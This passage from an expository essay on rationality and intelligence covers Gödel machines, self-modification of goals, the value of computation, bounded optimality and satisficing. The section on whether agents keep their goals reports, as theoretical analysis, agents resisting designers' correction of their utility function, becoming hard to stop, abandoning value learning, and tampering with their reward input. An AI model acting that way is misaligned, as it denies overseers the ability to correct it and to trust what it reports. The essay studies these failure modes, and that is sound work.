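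Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full consistency plausibly outweigh the benefits. This is a judgement about systems that don't exist yet, and he offers no measurements to support it. It is compatible with Omohundro's qualification about expense. Both expect some pressure towards consistency, but they disagree about how consistent it would make a system.

The third claim fails, according to Bales, because any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. The agent that pays to trade around the circle of fruit may value a banana at one o'clock above an apple at one o'clock, a carrot at two above a banana at two, and an apple at three above a carrot at three. It then gets what it paid for each time. This also undermines the money pump as evidence of a fault, because the three pence is a loss only if the agent cares about fruit and money in the same way at every hour.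 Omohundro makes this kind of assumption when he describes a chess-playing robot whose utility is the number of games it wins, and his predictions about the robot depend on that assumption.

Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that advanced systems will probably come closer to maximising expected utility than they otherwise would, especially in situations they meet often or in which people could exploit them. Making predictions from this claim also requires independent evidence about the systems' goals, perhaps from how developers train them. Bales suspects that such evidence may be more useful than the mathematical model, and he recommends using several models side by side.

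### How the Gödel machine works

Omohundro expects a system to deliberate carefully before modifying itself, because a bad change could spoil everything it does afterwards. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had already made this caution a strict rule in *Gödel Machines* (2003). His machine may rewrite any part of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

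The machine starts with a program p that has two parts. The *initial problem solver* deals with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The *proof searcher* runs alongside it and looks for proofs about what would happen if the machine changed p. It reasons from axioms that the designer has written into p, which cover:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one cycle to the next;
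- the rewards that various inputs bring and the costs of instructions and outputs;
- the environment, about which the designer may know only that it belongs to some set of possibilities;
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols;
- the machine's initial state, including the full text of p;
- the utility function.

The program p can contain a complete description of itself, because a program can include a routine that prints the program's whole text. This avoids an endless series of descriptions, each containing another.

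A typical utility function is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward in each cycle, t is the present cycle and T is the last cycle.

The proof searcher tries short programs called *proof techniques*. A proof technique can add to a proof only through fixed instructions, such as writing down an axiom or applying a rule of inference to two earlier lines, so it cannot insert an invalid step. One instruction copies part of the machine's current memory into the proof as an observed fact, because running a calculation is sometimes the fastest way to get its result. A proof technique can also write a candidate program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, that would rewrite p.

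The search succeeds when the last line of a proof is a *target theorem*, which has the form:

u[s(t₁) with switch bit 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switch bit 0, Env(t₁)]

The switch bit is a single digit in memory. If it is 1 at time t₁, the machine runs switchprog; otherwise it continues running p. The theorem therefore means that switching at t₁ has a higher expected utility than not switching. A checking routine then checks that t₁ has not passed, sets the bit to 1, waits until just after t₁ and transfers control to switchprog. The new code can overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher and the axioms, but not variables that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

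Schmidhuber also specifies the order of the search. Each proof technique gets a probability p that falls with its length. In phase i, every technique with p of at least 2^(−i) runs for up to p × 2^i steps. If the programming language has two instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has a probability of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. If it needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, it first gets enough time in phase 30. By the end of that phase, the search may have used about two billion steps.

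For a given technique, the search is slower than running that technique directly by a factor that does not depend on how hard the problem is. Computer scientists usually ignore such constant factors and call the method optimal in order of growth. But these factors do affect the machine's utility, so the proof searcher is itself a candidate for rewriting.

### What the Global Optimality Theorem shows

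Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem justifies a machine in adopting the first improvement it finds rather than waiting for a better one. If the axioms are consistent, switching to a program for which the machine has proved a target theorem has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. Waiting means leaving the switch bit at 0, which lets the old program run on, including the searcher and any rewrite the searcher finds later. The value of waiting therefore already includes the value of any better rewrite that waiting would bring.

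Suppose a machine has 1,000,000 cycles left and earns one unit of reward per 100 cycles. It has found a rewrite that takes 1,000 cycles to install and doubles this rate, but deletes the proof searcher. Switching would earn 999,000/50 = 19,980 units. With another 400,000 cycles, the searcher would find a rewrite that takes no time to install and quadruples the original rate. Waiting would earn 4,000 units before the discovery and 600,000/25 = 24,000 afterwards, or 28,000 in all. The target theorem for switching is therefore false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. If the first rewrite kept the searcher, switching would earn 8,000 units before the discovery and 23,960 afterwards, for a total of 31,960, which is more than waiting would earn. The machine should then switch if it can find the proof.

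The value of switching also depends on what the new program will do later, including how it will rewrite itself. According to Schmidhuber, this reduces all levels of self-improvement to one, because a proof that a change is good covers its effects on all later changes. A separate problem is whether a machine can prove that much about a successor that reasons the same way it does.

Comparing whole futures prevents hasty rewrites but can make the proof difficult, because the machine must show that waiting would not be better. It only has to prove which utility is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. If making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's life, its benefit may be easy to prove. Another example is a robot with an empty fridge at eight in the evening, half an hour before the shops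 close. It has no time to plan the best route, but it can change its plan to set out now and leave its other plans alone. Small rewrites like these are easier to justify because they give up few later options.

In all these cases, the utility function penalizes the machine for its own computation. The search for proofs uses up part of the machine's life, and the axioms can also attach a penalty to each instruction. This differs from Legg and Hutter's measure, in which the environment is paused while the agent thinks. Schmidhuber imagines a machine whose initial solver is Hutter's time-bounded version of AIXI, which has to complete an enormous set-up calculation before its first action. If the environment gives a reward for each press of a lever, and the axioms describe this simply enough, there is a short proof that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing.

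"Globally optimal" therefore has a narrow meaning here. A rewrite is optimal only relative to the alternatives that the initial searcher could go on to find, and only given the machine's axioms and utility function. Two machines with the same hardware and utility function but different initial axioms could adopt different programs and both satisfy the theorem. Bounded optimality is a stricter standard because it requires the best program that the machine can run, whether or not anyone can prove that it is the best. The theorem also does not guarantee that the searcher will find a proof. If it finds none, the machine runs its initial solver for its whole lifetime, and the time spent searching is wasted.

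Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so a machine that relies on proof may have to pass over real improvements even with unlimited time. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this because he thinks people could not do much in such cases either. His reply seems too quick, because people often adopt a change after trying it and finding that it works. Some later designs replace proof with tests for this reason.

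Another gap is that the axioms can be consistent, as the theorem assumes, and still describe the world wrongly. If they wrongly imply that a lever gives a reward, the machine may validly prove that it should delete its problem solver and press the lever for ever. Schmidhuber suggests a probabilistic version for error-prone hardware, in which theorems hold only with a certain probability, but the probabilities would also need a source.

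Even with true axioms, the machine need not become more intelligent. Schmidhuber notes that if endlessly repeating one action earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Its expected utility rises, but its score on Legg and Hutter's measure could fall sharply because it can no longer learn to do anything else. In a harder environment, a machine with a hundred years to live might prove that it should spend the first ten building faster hardware. The result of self-improvement depends on the utility function and the environment as well as on the quality of the reasoning.

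### Whether the agent keeps its goals

A machine that can rewrite all of its own code can also rewrite its utility function, and it might replace a demanding goal with one that assigns maximum utility to every outcome. Schmidhuber replies that a Gödel machine can make such a change only if it proves that the change is useful according to its present utility function. Omohundro makes a similar argument about self-improving systems. If an agent that loves books acquired the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it now values, so it has reason to protect its current goal.

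Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have a strange utility function that refers to itself, such as one that makes the agent value the time its stored utility function is zero. If storing the function takes a lot of memory, the agent might delete parts that it never expects to use. It might also deter an enemy by giving itself a desire for revenge and letting the enemy see it. He credits this last case to Carl Shulman.

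*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, 2016) examines when this argument for keeping one's goals holds. In its model, each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that sets the agent's next policy or utility function. The agent can make any modification at any time. What it does depends on how it values the futures that might follow, and the paper compares three ways of valuing them.

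A *hedonistic* agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have at that time. An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function but predicts its later actions as if its policy would stay the same no matter what it modifies. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function but correctly predicts that a modified successor will act on the new policy or goals.

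Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it earns an average of 0.5 per step while it tries to play well, and each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, for a total of 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5. Suppose also that after the replacement, when it values all moves equally, it plays badly and earns only 0.1 per step by the original utility function. If it still makes a good move in the step when it modifies itself, the three agents value the options as follows.

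| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching to "always 1" | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Is indifferent, so it may do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step, for the highest possible total of 10. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent always has an optimal policy of this kind. They warn that it might afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no incentive to change itself but also sees no harm in doing so, so it might damage itself by accident. They expect agents to be ignorant if their designers assumed that actions cannot affect the agent itself. AIXI is an example, since its model treats the agent and the environment as separate.

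For realistic agents, they prove that if the initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent goes on to adopt also acts optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the agent is acting optimally now and considers a new policy that would act worse after some percept. Because the agent gives every percept some probability, adopting this policy has a lower expected utility than keeping an optimal one, so the agent rejects it. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The result covers only situations that the agent can reach by its own choices, so a policy it adopts might still act badly in situations that never arise.

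Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that some optimal policy never modifies itself. This result is weaker because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, ignorant agents also have such a policy, alongside optimal policies that ruin them. The stronger theorem shows that no optimal choice by a realistic agent leads to a harmful modification, however the agent breaks ties. The designer therefore doesn't need to make the agent dislike self-modification, a dislike that could also discourage useful changes such as faster code.

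The theorem assumes that neither the utility function nor what happens in the world depends directly on the agent's modifications. This excludes Omohundro's exceptions. A utility function that refers to itself violates the assumption about utility. An enemy who reacts to the agent's desire for revenge violates the assumption about the world, because changing the utility function changes what the enemy does. The model also leaves out memory use.

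Everitt and colleagues list cases in which an agent causes trouble by keeping its goal. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they intended the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent may modify itself so that it stops learning. An agent may also remove a rule that makes it explore, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility in the short run.

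The agent might also leave its utility function alone and tamper with the evidence it receives. A chess agent that values the reward signal could alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. Omohundro's remedy is to define utility by what happens in the world, not by a counter inside the machine. A Gödel machine with the typical utility function above lacks this protection because it values reward inputs. Its target theorem makes it judge changes realistically, but a proof that seizing the input raises expected reward would count in favour of seizing it.

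Everitt and colleagues' result applies to an agent that knows what each modification will do and chooses optimally among them. They regard perfect rationality as a possible limit point for increasing intelligence, and call learning about the consequences of self-modification an important next step. A limited agent would have to work out those consequences under time pressure. Even if it valued its original goal in the realistic way, it could adopt a faster program without having time to discover that the program fails to pursue that goal.

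## Intelligence as the best use of a given machine

Metalevel rationality requires an agent to choose its computations as well as its actions. To choose its computations, the agent needs a way to measure the value of further computation.

### The value of a computation

A computation changes nothing in the world except by using up time, memory or energy. It is worth doing only because it may lead to a better action. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald therefore defined the *value of a computation* as the improvement it can be expected to make to a decision, minus its cost. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), which adopts their definition, measures the improvement by the agent's eventual utility and the cost usually by time or energy. For a computation c:

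VOC(c) = E[highest expected utility after c] − highest expected utility now − cost of c

The agent does not know in advance what c will return, so the first term averages over the possible results, taking for each one the value of the action that would then look best.

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applies the same idea to a medical program. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and the program must recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. Untreated respiratory failure would put her at high risk of cardiac arrest, but an unnecessary ventilator may keep her in hospital for a long time and expose her to pneumonia. The program estimates the probability of respiratory failure from a large network of medical facts, and the estimate gradually improves as it computes.

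Suppose the four outcomes have these utilities:

| | She is in failure | She is not in failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| No ventilator | 0 | 1 |

If p is the probability of failure, the expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2p with the ventilator and 1 − p without it. The two are equal at p = 0.25, so the program should recommend the ventilator whenever its estimate of p is above that. Its current estimate is 0.3, so if it has to answer now, it should recommend the ventilator, which has an expected utility of 0.74.

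Suppose that another minute of computing would change the estimate to either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. The program would recommend no ventilator at 0.1, for a utility of 0.9, and the ventilator at 0.5, for a utility of 0.7. The average is 0.8, so the minute improves the decision by 0.06. But the delay harms the woman if she is in failure. If it lowers the utility of treating her from 0.6 to 0.5, the average after the minute is 0.775, so the computation has a value of 0.775 − 0.74 = 0.035 and the program should continue. If the delay lowers that utility to 0.3, the average is 0.725, the value is −0.015, and the program should recommend the ventilator at once.

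The program can make this calculation without knowing what it will find in that minute. It needs only a rough idea of how much its estimates tend to move, which Horvitz and colleagues suggest it can learn from experience. They also define the value of getting the final answer instantly and without using any resources, which is the most that any amount of thinking about the probability can be worth. Here that value is 0.06 if the program would finish calculating the probability within the minute.

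*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu 1999), a summary of Russell and Wefald's work, lists two cases in which an agent should not compute: when the loss from the delay exceeds the gain from computing, and when the result cannot change the agent's choice. The second case would apply if the extra minute of computing could move the estimate only to 0.28 or 0.32, because the program would recommend the ventilator either way.

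In chess, this rule determines which lines of play a program examines. Russell's example is a good move to which the opponent has a stupid reply. The opponent is unlikely to make that reply, so there is little point in working out how to win after it. Russell reports very good results from a program that has no search method designed for the particular game. It estimates the value of each computation it could do next and does the most valuable one.

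However, judging computations one at a time can lead to mistakes. Suppose the first minute would move the ventilator estimate only to 0.28 or 0.32, but two minutes would move it to 0.1 or 0.5. A program that evaluates only the next minute will assign no value to continuing and will stop, even if the two minutes together are worth the delay. It could avoid this mistake by comparing whole sequences of computations, but with ten computations to choose from at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps.

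### Deciding how to decide

The ventilator calculation left out the time it took. To find that a minute of thought was worth 0.035, the program had to estimate what the minute might reveal and compare the recommendations that would follow, while the patient waited. It could first have worked out whether that estimate was worth making, but this would have taken time too.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes this regress as a series of decision problems facing someone saving for retirement. In the basic problem, D₀, she chooses how much money to save. But she can also deliberate before choosing, so D₁ adds the various ways of deliberating to her options. She can think about which of these to use, so D₂ adds ways of choosing among them, and so on without end. The reason for moving from D₀ to D₁ applies equally at every later step. The economist John Conlisk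 made a similar point about optimisation in general. Once we include the effort of solving a problem in the problem itself, we have a new problem that takes even more effort to solve. The regress makes it unclear which problem the saver faces and whether she has any rational option.

Barton Lipman offered a mathematical answer in 1991. By Thorstad's account, Lipman proves that the series of problems converges to a limit problem containing every action and every way of deliberating. The rational agent takes the best option in this limit problem, which determines what it should do at each lower level. Suppose the best option for someone booking a hotel is satisficing, or searching until a room meets a set standard and then taking it. It is then rational to book the room this search leads to, and irrational to deliberate further about how to choose. Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser had also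 treated the agent's problem as a limit in 1988. Mongin's theorem of 2000 instead identifies a level above which rational deliberation always ends in the same action. If so, the agent loses nothing by taking that action immediately.

These results show that the regress need not leave an agent without a rational option, but they give the agent little practical help. Lipman's series typically takes an uncountable number of steps to reach its limit, which is more than there are whole numbers. Thorstad objects that the effort of solving each problem rises quickly with its level while the benefit soon shrinks, so the limit is largely irrelevant to the problems that limited agents face. A defender can answer that the limit is only a standard, which an agent may meet without calculating anything. That is fair, but the agent would then have to meet the standard by luck, by habit or because someone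 designed the agent well.

Engineers usually stop the regress by making the top level very simple. If a fixed rule takes one second to divide a minute between planning and calculating, the program has the other 59 seconds for both. This works, but somebody has to choose the rule. Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, illustrates the difficulty with an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking. A gambler has to bet on which of two products is larger, where each is the product of two five-digit binary numbers (at most 31). He can multiply or guess, and he weighs the work of multiplying against the risk of guessing wrong. Hacking suggests that the work gets smaller at each higher level until one can ignore it. Tash replies that the rule for deciding whether to multiply seems more complicated to specify than either multiplying or guessing. There are also many possible rules,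 each ignoring different parts of what the gambler knows. Choosing among them is harder still, and Tash concludes that a designer outside the agent has to do it.

### Optimising over programs

Russell and Subramanian make the designer's choice the subject of their theory. Their definition of the bounded-optimal program is:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over every program l in L_M

- M is the machine, and L_M is the finite set of programs that it can run.
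- **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability p(E).
- V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) · U(h), where h is the history of the world that results when l runs on M in environment E, and U is the designer's utility function.
- "argmax" means the program for which this value is highest.

The perfectly rational agent function has almost the same definition, f_opt = argmax V(f, **E**), except that f ranges over all agent functions, feasible or not.

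This definition deals with the regress because V scores what happens in the world, including what happens while the program is computing. Time spent thinking about a move and time spent thinking about how to think about it both count as delay, so neither needs separate treatment. The agent does not choose its own program, so there is no further deliberation to account for. Bounded optimality and metalevel rationality would coincide for an agent built to make a single decision in a single situation, but they differ in the usual case, where one program has to deal with many situations.

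Russell draws a stronger conclusion, that "with a bounded system there is no notion of rational action that makes sense". In his view, the question of what an agent should do when it cannot calculate what it should do has no answer. We can ask only how to configure the agent to do best on average.

Many people will find this hard to accept because we do judge single actions by limited agents. Thorstad imagines a traveller who wants a room for under $150, within five miles of her conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. She passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and later books a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. Her method was sensible, but she would probably change her mind if someone showed her the two rooms side by side. Herbert Simon would have called the booking rational because appropriate deliberation produced it. Thorstad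 prefers to judge the method and the action separately, so a rational method can lead to an irrational action. His view seems closer to ordinary judgement, because a chess commentator will call a bad move a blunder even if the player managed her clock perfectly. But a designer can accept Thorstad's distinction and still build the program that Russell recommends.

### Three procedures and an uncertain deadline

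To prove that a program is the best possible, Russell and Subramanian need a very simple machine. Theirs runs a fixed sequence of decision procedures, each of which takes a known time and recommends an action of known average quality. When it receives a deadline signal or reaches the end of the sequence, the machine takes the best action recommended so far. The world then resets for the next task, so a program that does better on each task also does better overall.

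The example has three procedures: a fast one with a quality of 0.2 that takes 2 seconds, a middle one with a quality of 0.5 that takes 5 seconds, and a slow one with a quality of 0.7 that takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds, and the machine scores nothing if no procedure has finished by then.

| Program | Procedures finish at (seconds) | Calculation | Score |
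|---|---|---|---|
| Fast alone | 2 | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Middle alone | 5 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow alone | 7 | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Fast, then slow | 2, 9 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Fast, middle, slow | 2, 7, 14 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the deadline has a 50 per cent chance of falling between 2 and 7 seconds, when the machine has only the fast procedure's recommendation. It has a 30 per cent chance of falling later, when the machine also has the middle procedure's. The slow procedure never finishes.

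The procedure that gives the best answers is therefore not the best one to run. No program for this machine scores more than 0.25, and running the middle procedure alone does as well as running all three in sequence. The sequence has no advantage here because quality rises in proportion to running time. In many real tasks, though, the first few seconds of thought improve the answer most. If the fast procedure had a quality of 0.4, running it before the middle one would score 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35, compared with 0.32 for the best single procedure.

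Sequences help only because the deadline is unknown. With a known deadline, the best program is the single best procedure that finishes in time, so a machine with exactly 6 seconds should run the middle one. If there is no deadline but each second of running time reduces the result's value by a fixed amount, the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest quality after that reduction.

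Russell and Subramanian tested the approach on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the postcode on each letter, or reject the letter unread, before the next one arrives. They gave it 40 neural networks to choose from, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and assumed that accuracy rises quickly with running time at first and then levels off. By their formula, a one-second network reads 59 per cent of postcodes correctly and a two-second network 83 per cent. At the best working speed, six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the letters arrived less regularly. Russell and Subramanian infer that a limited agent in an unpredictable world should have a range of responses, from quick and crude to slow and sophisticated.

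### Asymptotic bounded optimality

A small change to the machine can change which program is best. In the example above, the middle procedure alone would score 0.375 on a machine twice as fast, but the slow one would score 0.455. A theory whose answer changes with every new processor supports few general conclusions. Russell and Subramanian also suspect that strict bounded optimality is too demanding to allow many interesting results about complex agents.

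Computer scientists had met a similar difficulty in comparing algorithms and dealt with it by ignoring constant factors, such as the gain from a trick that makes every step twice as fast. They still counted differences that widen as the input grows. For example, to sort a million items, one method may take about 20 million steps and another a trillion, and the gap is larger for longer lists.

Russell and Subramanian define *asymptotic bounded optimality* in the same spirit. A program l has this property on machine M if there are a speed-up factor k and a level of complexity n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀:

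V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**)

Here kM is the same machine running k times faster, and V* is the program's worst score in any environment of complexity n. In their words, the program is "basically along the right lines" and just needs a faster machine. They speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because a program of this kind controls how long it runs, and the environment keeps changing at its own pace in the meantime.

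The value of k must stay the same however complex the environments become. Suppose a delivery program has a minute to plan a round trip and reports nothing until it has checked every possible tour, while another program quickly finds a reasonably short one. Each additional city multiplies the number of tours, so the exhaustive program needs an ever larger speed-up, and no fixed k is enough. For traditional computing problems, where any correct answer will do and sooner is better, the algorithms that meet the definition are exactly those that computer scientists already call optimal.

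A designer who ignores constant factors can also write one program for every kind of time pressure. The designer finds the best program for a fixed deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and runs them in that order. None of the three procedures above finishes in 1 second, the fast one is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and the slow one is best for 8, so the combined program runs the fast procedure twice and then the slow one. On the original machine it scores only 0.16, because the slow procedure would finish after 11 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, the slow procedure finishes after 2.75 seconds and the program scores about 0.55, more than twice the best score on the original machine.

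In this simple case, a machine four times as fast is enough for any deadline. For any time t, one of the doubling limits lies between t and 2t. The limits up to and including that one add up to less than 4t, so the faster machine completes them all before t. The designer therefore does not need to know how likely each deadline is. If there is no deadline but each second of delay reduces the value of the answer, the program also needs a threshold for when an answer is good enough, which Russell and Subramanian supply from outside. This threshold plays the same role as the set standard in Simon's satisficing.

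An asymptotically bounded optimal program can still be useless on any existing computer if k is a billion, and the authors say they would be happy with such a program only if k were not enormous.

### Charging for computation directly

In these examples, computation lowers the agent's utility only because the world changes while the agent computes. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass include computation in the utility function itself. In their decision theory with costly computation, the agent chooses a program, and the agent's utility depends on the state of the world, the program's output and the complexity of running the program on its input. "Complexity" can stand for time, memory or anything else that the agent would rather not use.

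One of their examples is a bet on whether a number is prime. Half the numbers offered are prime. A correct answer wins £10, a wrong one loses £10, and declining to answer pays £1. Whether a number is prime follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the ideal agent of decision theory always knows the answer and always gives it. Now suppose testing a short number costs 10 pence and testing a very long one costs £12. The best program tests the short numbers, for a net £9.90 each, and declines the long ones, because £1 is better than the £2 loss from testing them or the zero it can expect from guessing. Declining is rational for this program even though it has all the information it needs to work out the answer.

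The two theories are close, since Russell and Subramanian's history of the world could also include an electricity bill. Halpern and Pass's main addition is to apply the idea to games, where the best program for one player depends on the other player's program. For example, two players might play rock-paper-scissors for a pound a round, using programs that cost 1 penny to run if they always play the same hand and 2 pence if they randomise. If the opponent randomises evenly, every hand does equally well, so the player should save a penny by always playing rock. The opponent should then always play paper, the player should answer with scissors, and so on. No two programs are therefore best replies to each other.

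Russell and Subramanian's theory always has a best program only because it holds the environment fixed. Their chess program faces a given population of grandmasters, who do not change their play in response to its design. When the environment includes other designers, there may be no best program for a given machine. In other games, limits on computing make cooperation easier. If two players with unlimited computing power know how many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma they will play, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. Abraham Neyman showed that almost complete cooperation is also an equilibrium if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian count this as a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

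### Whether the designer's problem is any easier

Tash argues that optimising over programs only moves the problem from the agent to its designer. Finding the program that plays the best possible speed chess on a given computer can be as intractable as finding the ideal strategy for speed chess. The designer also has limited time, and asking how she should use it to choose a program restarts the regress at her level. Tash concludes that rationality is a relation between an agent and a designer who judges it from outside, and that neither can apply the standard to itself.

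Part of the reply is that the designer can do the work in advance and use the result many times. In the mail sorter, 40 networks allow about a trillion sequences, even counting only those that run from the least to the most accurate. Russell and Subramanian found a method that builds the best sequence from shorter ones. Their formula for its running time gives on the order of 1.3 million steps, which a computer can do once before the first letter arrives. The agent would not have time to repeat this work for every letter.

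The designer does not need to know how good each procedure is either, because the system can learn this from examples. Russell and Subramanian prove that if each learned procedure's quality is within ε of the best possible for its running time, and each estimate of quality is within ε_q of the true value, then with high probability the resulting program's quality is within ε + 2ε_q of the optimum.

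These replies work for sequences of ready-made procedures, but nobody has anything comparable for chess on an eight-megabyte computer. John Binder showed that even for these sequences, a method may need an exponential number of look-ups in the worst case if it can learn about the deadlines only by looking up the probability for one moment at a time. Tash is therefore right that the theory does not tell designers how to find the best program in general, and that the same question can still be asked about the designers' own use of time.

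It is less clear that this counts against bounded optimality as a definition. The best program for a machine exists whether or not anyone can find it, and designers can still aim for it, just as an engineer can aim for a lighter bridge without knowing the lightest possible one. Unlike perfect rationality, this target is reached by some program on the machine. But a defender of bounded optimality who rejects perfect rationality because the ideal is hard to find has to explain why the same difficulty is tolerable here. The best explanation is that an approximate solution is useful. Any improvement in V improves what the machine does, whereas a step towards calculating the perfect move may be worthless when time runs out.

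The designer and the agent are also no longer separate when an agent learns while it works. Russell and Subramanian kept the learning process outside the agent in their proofs. They note that an agent with too little memory for everything it might need may have no stable best configuration, and would have to rewrite itself as its program became obsolete. The agent would then have to spend its own computing time searching for a better program, as a Gödel machine does. The definition still covers this case, because a program that rewrites itself is one of the programs in L_M and V counts the time it spends on rewriting. However, the methods for constructing optimal programs no longer apply.

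### Whose machine and which environments

A bounded-optimal program is best only for a particular machine and a particular set of environments. Eric Horvitz's page *Bounded optimality* describes a family of ideals, in which each set of constraints on a reasoning system defines its own class. This is little problem for an engineer who knows what hardware she has and where she will use it, but someone who wants to know what intelligence is may feel that the theory leaves the question unanswered.

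Asymptotic bounded optimality removes some of the dependence on the machine, because a program that has this property on one computer keeps it on a computer ten times faster. Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs will remain good over a fairly wide range of speeds, as long as the machine is neither so small that every extra byte changes the best design nor so powerful that it can calculate the ideal decision. Russell later suggested comparing whole classes of design, for instance by showing that every program of one kind falls behind the best programs of another as tasks become harder. Such a result would not depend on the details of one processor.

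The dependence on environments is harder to remove. If the deadline in the three-procedure example never came before 7 seconds, the slow procedure would always finish and score 0.7, and the middle one would be a poor choice. The universal program works with any pattern of deadlines, but its designer must still know how good each procedure's recommendations are in the world where the agent will work. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem because it depends on the choice of a reference machine. A designer can at least estimate p(E) from the letters that pass through a sorting office, which makes the choice of p(E) less arbitrary than that of a reference machine. But "bounded optimal" then describes how well an agent suits its work, so an unchanged agent can lose the property when its work changes.

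### Optimal for a poor machine

Suppose two machines face the three-procedure task. The slower one runs at the original speed with the best possible program and scores 0.25. The other is twice as fast but runs only the middle procedure, and scores 0.375. The slower machine is bounded optimal. The faster one is not, because a better program would score 0.455 on the same machine. If intelligence were the same as bounded optimality, the slower machine would be more intelligent even though it performs worse. A thermostat with one bit of memory might also be as intelligent as anything could be, if no other one-bit program would control the room's temperature better.

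Legg and Hutter's example of the rat with human abilities makes a similar point, which seems decisive against using bounded optimality to rank agents by intelligence. But Russell probably never meant to use it that way. In his interview, he describes intelligence as "the ability to act successfully" and says that the economists' definition of rationality in some sense captures what we want intelligence to be, though it isn't a workable basis for AI. This suggests that V, the agent's expected score in its environments, measures how intelligent it is, while the argmax shows how intelligent it could be on its machine. The thermostat, for example, has a perfect design but very little ability. On this reading, Russell and Subramanian's third claim is about what AI researchers should study, and it can be true even if "bounded optimal" is a bad translation of "intelligent".

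Russell was still defending the idea in 2016, arguing that it is closer to our informal notion of intelligence than perfect rationality is, and that it could narrow the gap between theory and practice. One argument for the first claim starts from the lookup table that stores AIXI's moves, which Legg and Hutter have to count as intelligent. Such a table will not fit into eight megabytes, so the best program for an eight-megabyte machine has to produce its behaviour from far less material, by finding regularities, reusing what it has worked out and choosing what to think about. Many people find these abilities missing from the table. An agent would need them because its machine is limited, so a definition that ignores those limits gives no reason for them.

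The explanation has limits. If the machine is large enough relative to the task, a table may still be the best program. Russell and Subramanian also warn that the details of optimal designs may be rather arcane. They compare them to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how a philosophy department admits doctoral students, in which the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. Researchers have used the same reasoning to reinterpret human errors as the product of a program that suits its hardware, which Russell says one can show "if you make enough assumptions".

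## Accounts of intelligence that do not rest on maximisation

Bounded optimality does not require the perfect move, but it still requires the best program. Other researchers do not require an optimum at all. Herbert Simon and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer study how people decide well without finding one. The AI researchers Pei Wang and François Chollet propose definitions of intelligence based, respectively, on the conditions under which an agent works and on how efficiently it learns.

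### Searching for something good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon replaces the scale of utilities with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, divided by the chooser's *aspiration level*. The chooser examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. The level tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are hard to find, though a persistent chooser may keep it where it is and search more widely instead.

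Simon gives the example of someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. One objection is that a rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon answers that offers may come one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

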